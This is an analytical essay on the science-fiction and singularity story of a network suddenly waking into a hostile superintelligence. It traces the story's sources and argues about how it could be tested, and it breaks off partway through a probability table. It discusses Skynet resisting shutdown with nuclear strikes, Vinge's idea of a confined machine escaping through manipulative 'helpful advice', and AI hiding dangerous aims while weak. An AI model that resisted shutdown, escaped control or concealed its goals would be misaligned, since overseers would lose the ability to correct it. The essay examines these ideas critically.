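# The story of an internet that suddenly wakes into superintelligence, and why it is hard to test

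## What the story says

The awakening story is a claim about the future found in both science fiction and writing about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which superhuman intelligence makes further change too fast or strange to predict. In its simplest form, a computer network, usually the internet, suddenly becomes a superhuman mind without anyone designing it to, then destroys humanity or turns people into software.

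Most people know this story from the Terminator films, in which Skynet is a network of American defence computers. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, learns fast, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing nuclear missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States, and three billion people die.

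Skynet only partly fits the story. A contractor builds it for the military, Congress pays for it, and the government deliberately puts it in charge of strategic weapons. Only its self-awareness and what follows are accidental. Robert J. Sawyer's novel *Wake* (2009) fits better. The World Wide Web itself wakes up and, according to Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?*, becomes the smartest entity on the planet after some learning. The third Terminator film (2003) falls between the two. The military commissions Skynet, but the program spreads across the internet disguised as a virus until it runs on thousands of servers, with no central machine to destroy.

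### Five separate claims

The story sounds like a single event. It is really five claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. The mind arises from a network, out of the connections among many machines.
2. Nobody intended it.
3. It arrives abruptly.
4. It is generally superintelligent and has goals of its own.
5. It destroys or digitises humanity.

The story claims that the network itself becomes a mind. This is a stronger claim than that people with good communications can solve problems together that none of them could solve alone, which they already do without anyone concluding that the group has become a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes the two possibilities in a passage from organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Nick Bostrom*. The internet might be the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence", or it might be more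 like a skull that houses "an emerging unified super-intellect". Only the unified kind fits the awakening story, and Bostrom says only that it is "at least conceivable". He pictures a network that has everything it needs for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and the growth starts when that ingredient is added. Somebody might well add it on purpose, so the awakening he describes need not be an accident.

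"Nobody intended it" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that nobody was trying to make a mind, as in Sawyer's novel. The weak reading is that people were trying to build a capable system and got far more than they planned, as with Skynet. The difference matters because many AI researchers take seriously something close to the weak reading, but not the strong one.

The abruptness in the story also covers two changes. The first is the onset of a mind where there was none, and the second is the climb from ordinary ability to ability far beyond people's. Skynet spends 25 days learning before it becomes self-aware, and then, according to a character in the first film, decides humanity's fate in a microsecond. Most tellings combine the two changes into one moment, but a network could acquire a rudimentary mind overnight and stay at that level for decades.

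The story has two possible endings. In one, humanity is "digitised", which here means mind uploading, or copying a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. Philosophers dispute whether an uploaded person has survived or has died and left a replica behind, so this ending may or may not be as bad as the other. Either ending requires some means of acting on the physical world. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the whole idea, makes this point in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* with a thought experiment about cheap 3-D-printed assassination drones. In one version teenagers or terrorists send them out to kill, and in the other a self-directed AI does. Lanier thinks it makes little difference which, since the drones do the harm, and he would have societies control the drones. He is right that a mind with no means of acting on the physical world is not yet a catastrophe, whether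 or not one accepts his conclusion. Skynet, for example, has missiles because a government gave them to it.

The story requires all five claims to be true, so it can be improbable even if each claim is fairly likely. If someone gives each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole story has a probability of about 3%. At 80% for each claim, it is still only about 33%. These figures are illustrations, not anyone's estimates. They also don't limit the probability of disaster from AI in general, which could happen without a network mind or an accident.

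### The basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it "a little bit of a marketing term" in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*. He says it distinguishes researchers who see themselves as working on the long-term goal from colleagues who have supposedly lost sight of it, though he does not believe they have.

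A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain. This is essentially Bostrom's definition, and it excludes a program that beats every human at only one board game.

An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Recursive self-improvement is this loop, in which AI systems repeatedly do the work that produces more capable AI systems. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, however it happens, and a "fast" takeoff lasts days to months.

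Some people now use the word "singularity" far more loosely than the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which is also a main source of the "waking" network, Vinge treated superhuman intelligence as essential to the singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, while describing a continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. So someone who announces the singularity isn't necessarily claiming that anything sudden has happened.

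Emergence occurs when a system has a property that its parts lack. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Slate that a single nerve cell in his brain feels nothing, but a hundred billion of them together can feel pain and see blue. He thinks the same might be true of computers on the internet. Emergence is common (traffic jams are another example), so the word explains little without an account of which property will appear and under what conditions.

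An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The task usually comes from a person, so an agent in this sense may have no goals of its own.

### What "waking up" runs together

When a person wakes in the morning, experience, competence and desires return together. Describing a network as "waking up" implies that it also gains three things at once: consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the system; capability, meaning skill at solving problems; and the pursuit of goals. A machine may have some of these without the others.

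Koch's own speculation is about an internet that has experiences but no plans. He thinks it might feel like something to be the internet even today, but he compares such a network to a newborn baby. It would be "utterly naive to the world", and since it never had to evolve among predators and rivals, it might have none of the survival instincts people have. Koch said the idea did not worry him.

A superintelligent translator is an example of capability alone. It translates any text better than the best human could, and then it stops. It need not feel anything, and it has no project that switching it off would interrupt. The definition in a 2021 version of Wikipedia's article on superintelligence covered problem-solving systems of this kind, whether or not their abilities belong to an agent that acts in the world.

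An ordinary computer worm pursues a goal in a thin sense, because it copies itself from machine to machine and keeps going when one route fails. That goal is a few lines of code that somebody wrote. The worm understands nothing about the world and presumably feels nothing.

There are also mixed cases, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. It is highly capable in one domain and plays to win. Russell told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* that it also learns to control its own deliberations, so that it reaches good moves with less computation. This is a modest kind of self-management, but hardly anyone thinks it feels like something to be AlphaGo.

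The Terminator films use the word "self-aware", which adds to the confusion. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates three questions: whether a machine really understands things, whether it knows about itself and its own thinking, and whether it has subjective experience. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, think any superintelligence would have to be extremely good at modelling itself, since it would need to debug its own reasoning and predict the effects of its own actions. Their best guess is that it would not need subjective experience, just as a submarine does not need to swim like a person to move through water.

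They call this a guess and allow that self-modelling might turn out to be inseparable from consciousness. That link would need an argument, but the awakening story usually assumes it, along with a second link from self-awareness to hostility. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet turns hostile so soon after becoming self-aware that the two look like one step. In the plot, it turns hostile because its operators try to shut it down and it wants to go on existing. That desire is an extra assumption, and it would not hold for a conscious network without survival instincts, such as Koch describes.

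Whether the internet could be conscious doesn't settle whether it would be dangerous. It could be conscious and harmless, and a system that feels nothing could be lethal if it had enough capability, a goal that conflicts with human survival, and some way to act.

### Risk from AI that companies build on purpose

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Their main concern today is with systems that identifiable companies design, pay for, train and sell, rather than with an internet that wakes up. Engineers adjust a very large program until it performs well in training, instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and researchers worry that it may end up with aims that nobody chose. Soares compares the process with human evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things. He said on the podcast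 Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Neither that account nor Bostrom's well-known paperclip example involves hatred or a moment of waking. In the version told in Fourmilab's review of his book *Superintelligence*, a paperclip factory installs a high-end computing system to handle design, manufacturing and distribution. The system is connected to the internet and makes the leap to superintelligence. The example assumes that the machine will always keep the motivation its owners gave it. The danger is that a powerful enough machine can sacrifice everything else to a goal as dull as making paperclips. The internet is only the machine's route to the outside world and is not what its mind is made of.

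The story and the safety researchers' account both claim that a generally superintelligent system will have goals of its own and that humanity may not survive it. The safety literature discusses uploading much less than extinction. Safety researchers disagree about how abrupt the change would be. Some expect an intelligence explosion lasting weeks and others expect a climb over years, but the case for concern does not depend on which is right. It also does not depend on the mind arising from a network. Safety researchers accept half of the claim that "nobody intended it", because companies intend to build very capable systems but may not intend the aims those systems end up with.

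That half makes a large practical difference, because it leaves somebody to regulate. Russell wants developers to show, before they deploy a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a strict threshold. Tanit Koch reports his arithmetic in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. People accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. For extinction, a tolerable figure might be one in 100 million, and some chief executives of AI companies put the actual risk nearer one in ten, which is ten million times too high. These inputs are debatable, especially the executives' figure, which is an opinion and not a measurement. Still, the demand makes sense only if there is a developer and a date of deployment. Bostrom's remedies assume the same. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a critical review essay, describes him as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced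 AI development, perhaps even its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Neither proposal would apply to anyone if the internet woke by itself.

In Edge, Lanier objects to the expectation of a threshold beyond which a new kind of personhood "would soon gain all power", and he likens it to old religious ideas about a deity who runs the world. He directs this criticism at safety researchers' fears about laboratories as much as at films. The comparison has some basis, because both the researchers and the films rely on the assumption that great intelligence brings great power. But a resemblance to religion does not show that the assumption is false, and the worry about trained systems does not require a sharp threshold or a new person.

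The films may have done another kind of harm. Air Mail's *The View from Here*, an August 2026 piece about Russell's decades of warnings, suggests that Hollywood perhaps lulled people into treating runaway machine intelligence as mere science fiction. If so, they made a bad inference, because someone who decides, with good reason, that routers and servers will never wake up has learned nothing about a system that a company is training to plan, write code and act on its own.

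## Where the story comes from

The awakening story comes from magazine fiction, a Jesuit's theology, a statistician's essay and a talk at a NASA symposium. These texts are good evidence of how people came to hold the idea and what its originators meant by it, but they cannot show that it is likely. A short story about a waking network shows only that somebody imagined one, and later stories add little because their writers may well have read the earlier ones.

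The story's five claims also have different origins. Some writers imagined a network that came alive, some a machine that improved itself, and some a planetary mind with people as its cells. Hardly any of them made all five claims.

### A telephone network comes alive

Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" tells a similar story about the telephone network. It opens with every telephone in the world ringing at once. A group of telephone engineers compare the system's switches with nerve cells and conclude that a recent satellite link-up has joined enough of them to make a brain. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a summary by the journalist John Markoff, who describes a network that "spontaneously acts like a newborn baby" and causes global chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

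In Clarke's story, nobody meant to make a mind, and it arrives more or less overnight. It isn't superintelligent, and it does damage the way an infant does, by grabbing whatever is within reach. Koch also compared a conscious internet to a newborn, but he found the thought reassuring. Clarke's network is more dangerous because it can control trains and missiles.

The story almost certainly first appeared in Playboy in January 1965. The index of science fiction at Locus and the Clarke bibliography in Lakdiva's *Arthur C. Clarke* both list it there, and neither lists an earlier printing. History of Information dates the story to 1961. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Internet* gives both January 1964 and January 1965, and the encyclopedia's account of Playboy repeats January 1964. That account also dates another Clarke story, "I Remember Babylon", to March 1960, while Locus and Lakdiva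 both give May, so the encyclopedia's dates for the magazine deserve little trust.

Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954) predates Clarke's. In it, engineers connect the computers of every inhabited planet and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now, and a bolt of lightning strikes down the man who lunges for the switch. Brown's engineers connect the computers on purpose, though they get far more than they expected. A panicked attempt to switch the machine off also appears in *Terminator 2*.

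The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction groups these two stories together as early examples of "a vague sense that sufficient connectivity could spontaneously generate inimical AIs". "Vague" is a fair description, even though Clarke's engineers at least have a theory that enough connected switches make a mind. The theory doesn't explain what the switches compute or why the resulting mind should want anything.

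In another kind of plot, which includes the third Terminator film, the AI is a program that spreads through a network of machines that would not have woken up by themselves. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the AI spreads through linked mainframe computers. People often group these plots with Clarke's because both end with something hostile in the network. But they depend on different claims about the world, and programs can already spread by themselves, as computer worms do.

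Clarke's story, about a network that wakes up and wrecks civilisation, may have helped inspire the World Wide Web. The encyclopedia reports that Tim Berners-Lee named it as one of the seeds of his original idea. (It also calls him the inventor of the internet, but he invented the Web, the system of linked pages that runs on it.) The story's influence has no bearing on whether the Web could wake up.

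### The global brain

A more hopeful tradition also describes a planet-wide mind. The French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a "noosphere" in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death. The noosphere is a layer of thought that humans have spread around the Earth, as living things earlier spread the biosphere. He expected it to grow denser and more unified until it converged on the "Omega Point", which he identified with God. H. G. Wells had already proposed a related secular idea in *World Brain* (1938), a collection of essays and talks. He wanted a permanent, constantly updated world encyclopaedia to serve as humanity's shared memory.

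The British writer Peter Russell applied the idea to telecommunications in *The Awakening Earth* (1982), published in the United States as *The Global Brain*. He reasoned that a simple living cell contains roughly ten billion atoms and the human cortex roughly ten billion nerve cells. The world's population was heading for ten billion, and telecommunications were linking people as nerve fibres link cells. He therefore thought humanity might be approaching a similar threshold, beyond which a new level of organisation would appear.

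This is Clarke's theory again, with people in place of telephone switches, and it has the same weakness. A cubic metre of fine sand contains roughly ten billion grains without being alive or intelligent. Living cells and brains work because of how their parts are arranged, and evolution took a very long time to find those arrangements. Two cases with roughly the same number of parts are also weak evidence for a general law.

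The global brain also differs from the awakening story in important ways. Its cells are people, so it could hardly destroy humanity without destroying itself. Teilhard and Russell both looked forward to it. It doesn't need to arrive in one night, since Teilhard was thinking on the timescale of evolution. The awakening story shares this tradition's scale and, in Russell's case, the word "awakening".

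### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good published his argument in 1965, the same year as Clarke's story, but it is not about networks waking up. Good was a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. He begins by defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Vinge quotes this definition at length.

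Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People would then not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

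The first step of Good's argument follows from his definition, since a machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats human designers at design. For an explosion, each generation of machines must also be able to improve on itself by a worthwhile amount, and the improvements must not become so difficult that each takes longer than the last. Good does not argue that these conditions would hold, and says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers have tried to supply the missing argument with mathematical models.

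Good's proviso about docility is odd because it relies on the machine itself to teach people how to control it. He was an enthusiast at the time, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. The comparison assumes that the machine would have purposes people didn't give it, just as humans' purposes don't come from rabbits. But Good defined his machine entirely by what it can do, which leaves open whether it has purposes of its own. A superintelligent translator that stops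 when the translation is finished, for example, would still be a tool.

The story's climb to superintelligence comes from Good's argument, but in his version engineers build the machine deliberately rather than by accident, and it doesn't have to be conscious.

### Vinge's network has people in it

Vinge's 1993 essay brings these ideas together, and people who retell the awakening story often trace it to him. He wrote it for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Near the start he lists four routes to superhuman intelligence:

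- people may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks "(and their associated users)" may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity;
- the interfaces between computers and people may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

In both versions of Vinge's network route to superintelligence, the network wakes up together with the people who use it. The original mentions these users in brackets. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly altered version published in the magazine Whole Earth Review, removes the brackets but keeps the users.

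Later in the essay, Vinge classes networks as a form of "Intelligence Amplification", which he contrasts with AI. He reasons that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information is, in some sense, an increase in natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he thought, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also considered amplification much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings, and building on them should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one.

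Vinge's example of a network mind was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups where, among much else, computer administrators helped one another. He joked that the computer systems of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the Usenet "group mind" to support the people running them. He thought the internet was progressing faster than any other project on his amplification list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". But he attributed this potential to "millions of humanly intelligent agents (ourselves)" as well as to growing connectivity, bandwidth, storage and speed.

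This is close to what Bostrom later called a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. Any danger it posed would be like the danger posed by a very capable society.

The story's suddenness comes from a different passage, in which Vinge imagines the singularity arriving. He expects the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved, and imagines them saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters...." He then writes that if networking is widespread enough to reach embedded systems everywhere, "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened".

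The most natural reading is that Vinge is describing one event from two positions. Researchers who have been adjusting AI models in a laboratory find that one finally works, and the result reaches so many connected devices so quickly that, to people outside, everything appears to have come alive. His phrase "may seem as if" supports this reading because it describes appearances. A reader could instead take him to mean that the devices themselves wake up, an idea he did develop later. Even on that reading, the people he shows being surprised are AI researchers, who were trying to build a mind and were wrong about when they would succeed.

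The awakening story combines the waking network from Vinge's list of routes with the suddenness of his laboratory scene, but leaves out the users and the researchers. The result is roughly Clarke's plot with the added authority of a NASA symposium.

Vinge's argument that the singularity is inevitable doesn't support the accidental version either, because it is about competitors who are trying to build something. He argues that if the singularity can happen it will, even if every government fears it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

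Vinge is more confident about the speed of the change than his evidence justifies. He reasons that an intellectual runaway would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution, and he compares it with the rise of humans among the animals. For changes that take hours, he points to Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a science-fiction story about a scientist who engineers intelligent cells. Nine of the essay's thirty numbered sources are works of fiction, two of them his own. Vinge says openly that science-fiction writers may have been the first to feel the singularity's effects, when careful extrapolation led them to a future they could not write about. Fiction is a reasonable source for a speculative essay by a novelist, but anyone who cites the essay as scientific support for an overnight awakening is relying partly on short stories.

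Vinge does explain how a superhuman machine might escape human control. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate with the outside only through a narrow channel, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He concludes that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. The thought experiment is a good warning against relying on confinement, but it imagines a human prisoner who wants to get out and doesn't establish whether a machine would want the same.

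He considers human extinction a possible outcome, but not necessarily the scariest. He suggests that minds of roughly human ability might survive as components of larger ones, each devoted to a narrow chore so single-mindedly that a person who behaved that way would have been put in a mental hospital. He also writes that even an internet that "wakes up along with all mankind" can look like a nightmare, and cites Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which Earth's population has merged into one group mind. The magazine version of the essay omits this remark. The remark expresses a fear of being absorbed, which makes sense only because people are part of the network.

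### Digital Gaia

Vinge returned to networks in a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he now had five scenarios and thought any of them could happen by 2030. Two of them involve networks. In the Internet Scenario, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being". In the Digital Gaia Scenario, the network of microprocessors embedded in cars, appliances and machinery does the same.

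Digital Gaia is the closest Vinge came to the awakening story, because its definition leaves people out. It still differs from that story because the network only has to be "sufficiently effective to be considered" superhuman, and someone has to decide how effective is enough. Such a network could improve steadily for decades with no moment at which it woke up. If the threshold is low enough, humanity with its search engines and databases might already meet the definition in the Internet Scenario.

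In the same essay, Vinge discusses what he calls a "hard takeoff", in which the world is transformed within hours. He says this "would probably be the result of intentional research", perhaps by a group exploring the possibilities of its own general theory until an experiment succeeds.

He bases the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on the Slammer worm, malicious code that infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. Slammer is evidence of how fast something can spread once it exists. But it was a tiny program with no intelligence, so it isn't evidence of how fast a program can become intelligent. He also points to early humans, who could bring about change far faster than other animals. This comparison shows that a new kind of intelligence can transform the world quickly relative to what came before. But what came before was natural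 selection, which is so slow that a change could take many thousands of years and still be quick by comparison.

His view had softened by the time he spoke to AI researchers two years later. Vinge (2010) lists "Computer Networks plus Humanity" and Digital Gaia as separate paths to the singularity, alongside AI and intelligence amplification. He observes that the human side of the first path can never exceed a few billion people, whereas the machines have much more room to grow. He still finds that path encouraging, because something like humanity might guide what follows. He describes Digital Gaia as connected sensors, logic and devices that act on the world and are present almost everywhere, including inside people, and calls it a "clearcut, credible path". As an example, he cites the novelist Karl Schroeder, who imagines dust motes so capable that they evolve an aircraft when someone asks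 for one.

Vinge still regarded the rise of humankind as the most recent precedent, but he had also come to think that the Cambrian explosion might be a better guide. About half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He suggested that the coming era might see as much variety and change in decades, which is extremely fast by biological standards but very slow compared with Skynet's sudden awakening. He also gave post-singularity minds a reason to keep ordinary humans around, since disasters can happen to any kind of being and humans would make an "all-purpose backup".

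In both the 1993 essay and the 2010 talk, Vinge treats the number of routes to the singularity as a reason for confidence that one of them will work. This is reasonable as long as the routes do not all depend on the same doubtful assumption. But the argument supports the singularity in general, not any particular route. Someone who believes in the singularity because there are so many ways to reach it has less reason to insist on a waking network, since the singularity could happen without one.

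### How people came to be digitised

The ending in which humanity becomes software has a separate history, and it began mostly as a hope. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956) describes a city whose computers store its citizens and recreate them over vast stretches of time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a procedure for turning a person into software in *Mind Children* (1988). In it, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. For each layer, it writes a program that reproduces the layer's behaviour, checks the simulation against the original, and then removes the tissue. Once the whole brain has been removed, the patient, if Moravec is right, is awake in a computer.

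Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became the best-known advocate of the singularity, brought uploading to a wide readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected people to merge with their machines gradually, starting with devices in the brain, so there might never be a single day on which anyone moved from a brain to a machine. He also divides the history of the universe into six epochs and calls the last "The Universe Wakes Up". In that epoch, human beings, or what they have become, wake the universe by spreading intelligence outwards from Earth and turning matter into something that computes.

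In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on human-centred possibilities such as mind uploads and virtual realities. He found these interesting but only a small part of what might happen. In his 1993 essay, he had also questioned the immortality that uploading promises. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up like a tape loop, and one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it started as.

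These writers mainly treated uploading as a choice, but in the awakening story a machine uploads everybody. That version also appeared in fiction. Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in the 1990s and published it online in 2002. Prime Intellect is a supercomputer, and its designer has bound it to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. It discovers how to manipulate physical reality and soon moves all of humanity into a simulation where nobody can die, which some people find unbearable.

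Williams's computer takes over abruptly and digitises everyone because it is obeying its instructions. An engineer designed it, in a building, with safeguards. The novel belongs with the literature about giving a powerful system a badly chosen goal. To turn it into the awakening story, a reteller has to replace the engineer with a network.

### Dissent from inside, and the charge of religion

Not everyone who took the singularity seriously accepted the idea of a network waking up. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, wrote *The Spike* (1997), one of the first popular books on the subject. He rejected the theory in Clarke's story, denying that a telephone network would ever wake up on reaching some critical density of connections.

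Other critics object to the whole body of ideas. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In those texts, the present world is deeply inadequate, a transformation is about to end it, and the saved will then live in a perfected world in new bodies. In the technical version, the new bodies are made of software. Lanier's comparison with a deity who runs the world is a similar criticism, and people jokingly call the singularity "the rapture of the nerds".

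The resemblance to religion is explicit in several of the story's sources. Teilhard was a priest and intended his Omega Point as theology. Brown's computer announces that it is God. Near the end of his 1993 essay, Vinge approvingly quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that God is what mind becomes when it has grown beyond our comprehension.

In the 2010 talk, Vinge answers the "rapture" joke by saying that if Digital Gaia resembles a religion, it resembles animism, the belief that spirits inhabit ordinary objects, rather than apocalypse. He adds that one can find religious analogies "in all directions", mainly because technology now bears on the deepest questions about mind. This is a fair reply for Digital Gaia, in which intelligence spreads into everything and no last day is required. The reply is weaker for the awakening story. Geraci's comparison fits that story very well, because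 it has a last day, a being of overwhelming power and, in one version, a life after the body.

Even a perfect fit would not show whether the story is true. Judging a claim by where it came from, instead of by the reasons for and against it, is a mistake philosophers call the "genetic fallacy". Georges Lemaître was a Catholic priest when he proposed, in 1931, that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", and some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis. Observations later settled the matter in Lemaître's favor, above all the discovery in the 1960s of faint microwave radiation left over from the early universe.

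Most people know the story from novels and films. A machine that suddenly wakes up hostile is more dramatic than one that improves gradually, so writers had good reason to choose that version whether or not it was plausible. The story's popularity is therefore no reason to believe it, though it would count for something if many people had reached the same conclusion independently from different evidence.

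## What a test of the story would require

An observation is evidence for the awakening story only if it is more likely when the story is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the first probability by the second. At the start of Clarke's story, every telephone in the world rings at once. If the telephone network had woken up, the chance of that might be one in two. If it had not, the chance of a fault that rang every telephone might be one in a million. The likelihood ratio would then be 500,000. By contrast, an afternoon's outage at a large cloud-computing company is almost no evidence, because such outages often happen for ordinary reasons and the ratio is therefore close to 1.

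A person revises an opinion by multiplying their starting odds by the likelihood ratio. On these invented figures, someone who gave Clarke's plot odds of one to a million before the telephones rang would have to give it odds of one to two afterward, a probability of one in three.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. In the clearest case, the observation would be impossible if the claim were true. The philosopher Karl Popper treated falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. In *Vulgopopperianism*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2017) recalls Popper's famous example about swans. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans refutes the claim that a non-white swan exists somewhere.

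A single awakening would prove the claim "some day a network will wake up", but no number of years without one could refute it. This problem is not peculiar to this story, since "some day someone will cure the common cold" has the same form. Adding a deadline would make the claim refutable. "A network will wake up before 2100" would be false if none had done so by the first day of 2100.

### What protects the story from a test

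Most versions of the story set no deadline. *Terminator 2* set one of August 29, 1997, which passed without a nuclear war, but nobody treats a film as a forecast. Vinge is an exception because he gave dates and named conditions under which he would be wrong. Without such dates or conditions, a believer never has to admit that the story is wrong, however many years pass uneventfully.

The story also has no early stages to look for, because the network goes from nothing to superintelligence in a night. A sudden event can still be predicted if there is a theory of its threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, the chain reaction could sustain itself only once the pile of graphite and uranium was large enough. The physicists had a theory of this threshold, so they could count neutrons as they added each layer and work out in advance roughly which layer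 would start the reaction. Clarke's engineers don't say how many switches the network needs, and they have nothing to count as it grows. Measurements of fast growth wouldn't be enough without such a theory, because the early part of a runaway process fits several different curves.

A believer can also say that the network has already woken and is keeping quiet. Bostrom similarly argues that an AI built by a company might have dangerous aims but behave well while it is weak, so its good behaviour would not show that it was safe. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Why ai doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, compares this argument to sceptical theism, which holds that people cannot infer from apparently pointless suffering that God has no good reason for it, because God's reasons may lie beyond human understanding. In both cases, an appeal to a superior mind makes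 appearances worthless as evidence. Danaher thinks the parallel could discredit the AI pessimists or give people another reason to join them.

The internet would seem silent whether nothing had woken up or something had woken up and was hiding, so silence cannot distinguish the two. But the hiding version needs extra assumptions. The network has to be able to hide as soon as it wakes, whereas Clarke's gives itself away at once. It also needs machines to run on. Data-centre operators can notice when hidden cryptocurrency miners use up their processors and electricity, and a large mind on borrowed machines should leave similar traces. A mind could also go unnoticed without hiding. Patchwork AGI, meaning general intelligence that arises from many narrower AI agents working together, might go unrecognised because nobody tests the group as a whole.

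The word "singularity" causes a different problem, because people change what it means. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nobody outside can see. *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, by the writer Cory Doctorow, describes Vinge's singularity as a "black hole in history". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that people hotly debated Altman's announcement on social media.

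Altman found life past the horizon "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Robots were not yet walking the streets, he wrote, and people still died of disease. Those observations would be good evidence that Vinge's singularity, in which events run away so fast that they surprise even the researchers, had not begun. They are compatible with Altman's gentler process, which concerns AI that companies build and has nothing to do with a network waking up. He may be right about that process, but counting it as a success for Vinge's prediction would be a mistake, because then both a sudden upheaval and the lack of one would confirm that the singularity had come.

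This looseness is older than Altman's essay. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) draws on years of work that included editing a volume of essays by supporters and critics. He found that accounts disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. He concluded that the careful accounts still share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. But he allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and people living through one that took decades would find it hard to tell from ordinary fast growth. A version of the story can be tested on speed only if it specifies the speed in advance.

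Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire from earlier fires, but no network is known to have woken up, so there are no past cases to estimate from. Simple formulas for unprecedented events don't help much. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has failed to happen in thirty yearly trials a 1 in 32 chance of happening next year. It would give an impossible event the same chance, because it uses only the record of past trials and no information about networks or minds.

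And if the awakening kills everyone, nobody is left to record that the story was true.

### What thirty quiet years are worth

Years without an awakening are still evidence against the story, and a simple model shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose that the chance of an awakening is the same every year and that people would notice one. The internet has been in wide public use for roughly thirty years. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability of thirty years without an awakening is 0.9^30, or about 0.04. At a yearly chance of 2% it is 0.55, and at 0.1% it is 0.97. If networks never wake up, the probability is 1, so each of these figures is also the likelihood ratio between that version of the story and the claim that networks never wake up.

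| Yearly chance of awakening | Probability of 30 quiet years | Probability of this version afterwards, starting from 50% | Quiet years needed for evidence of 20 to 1 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 4% | 29 |
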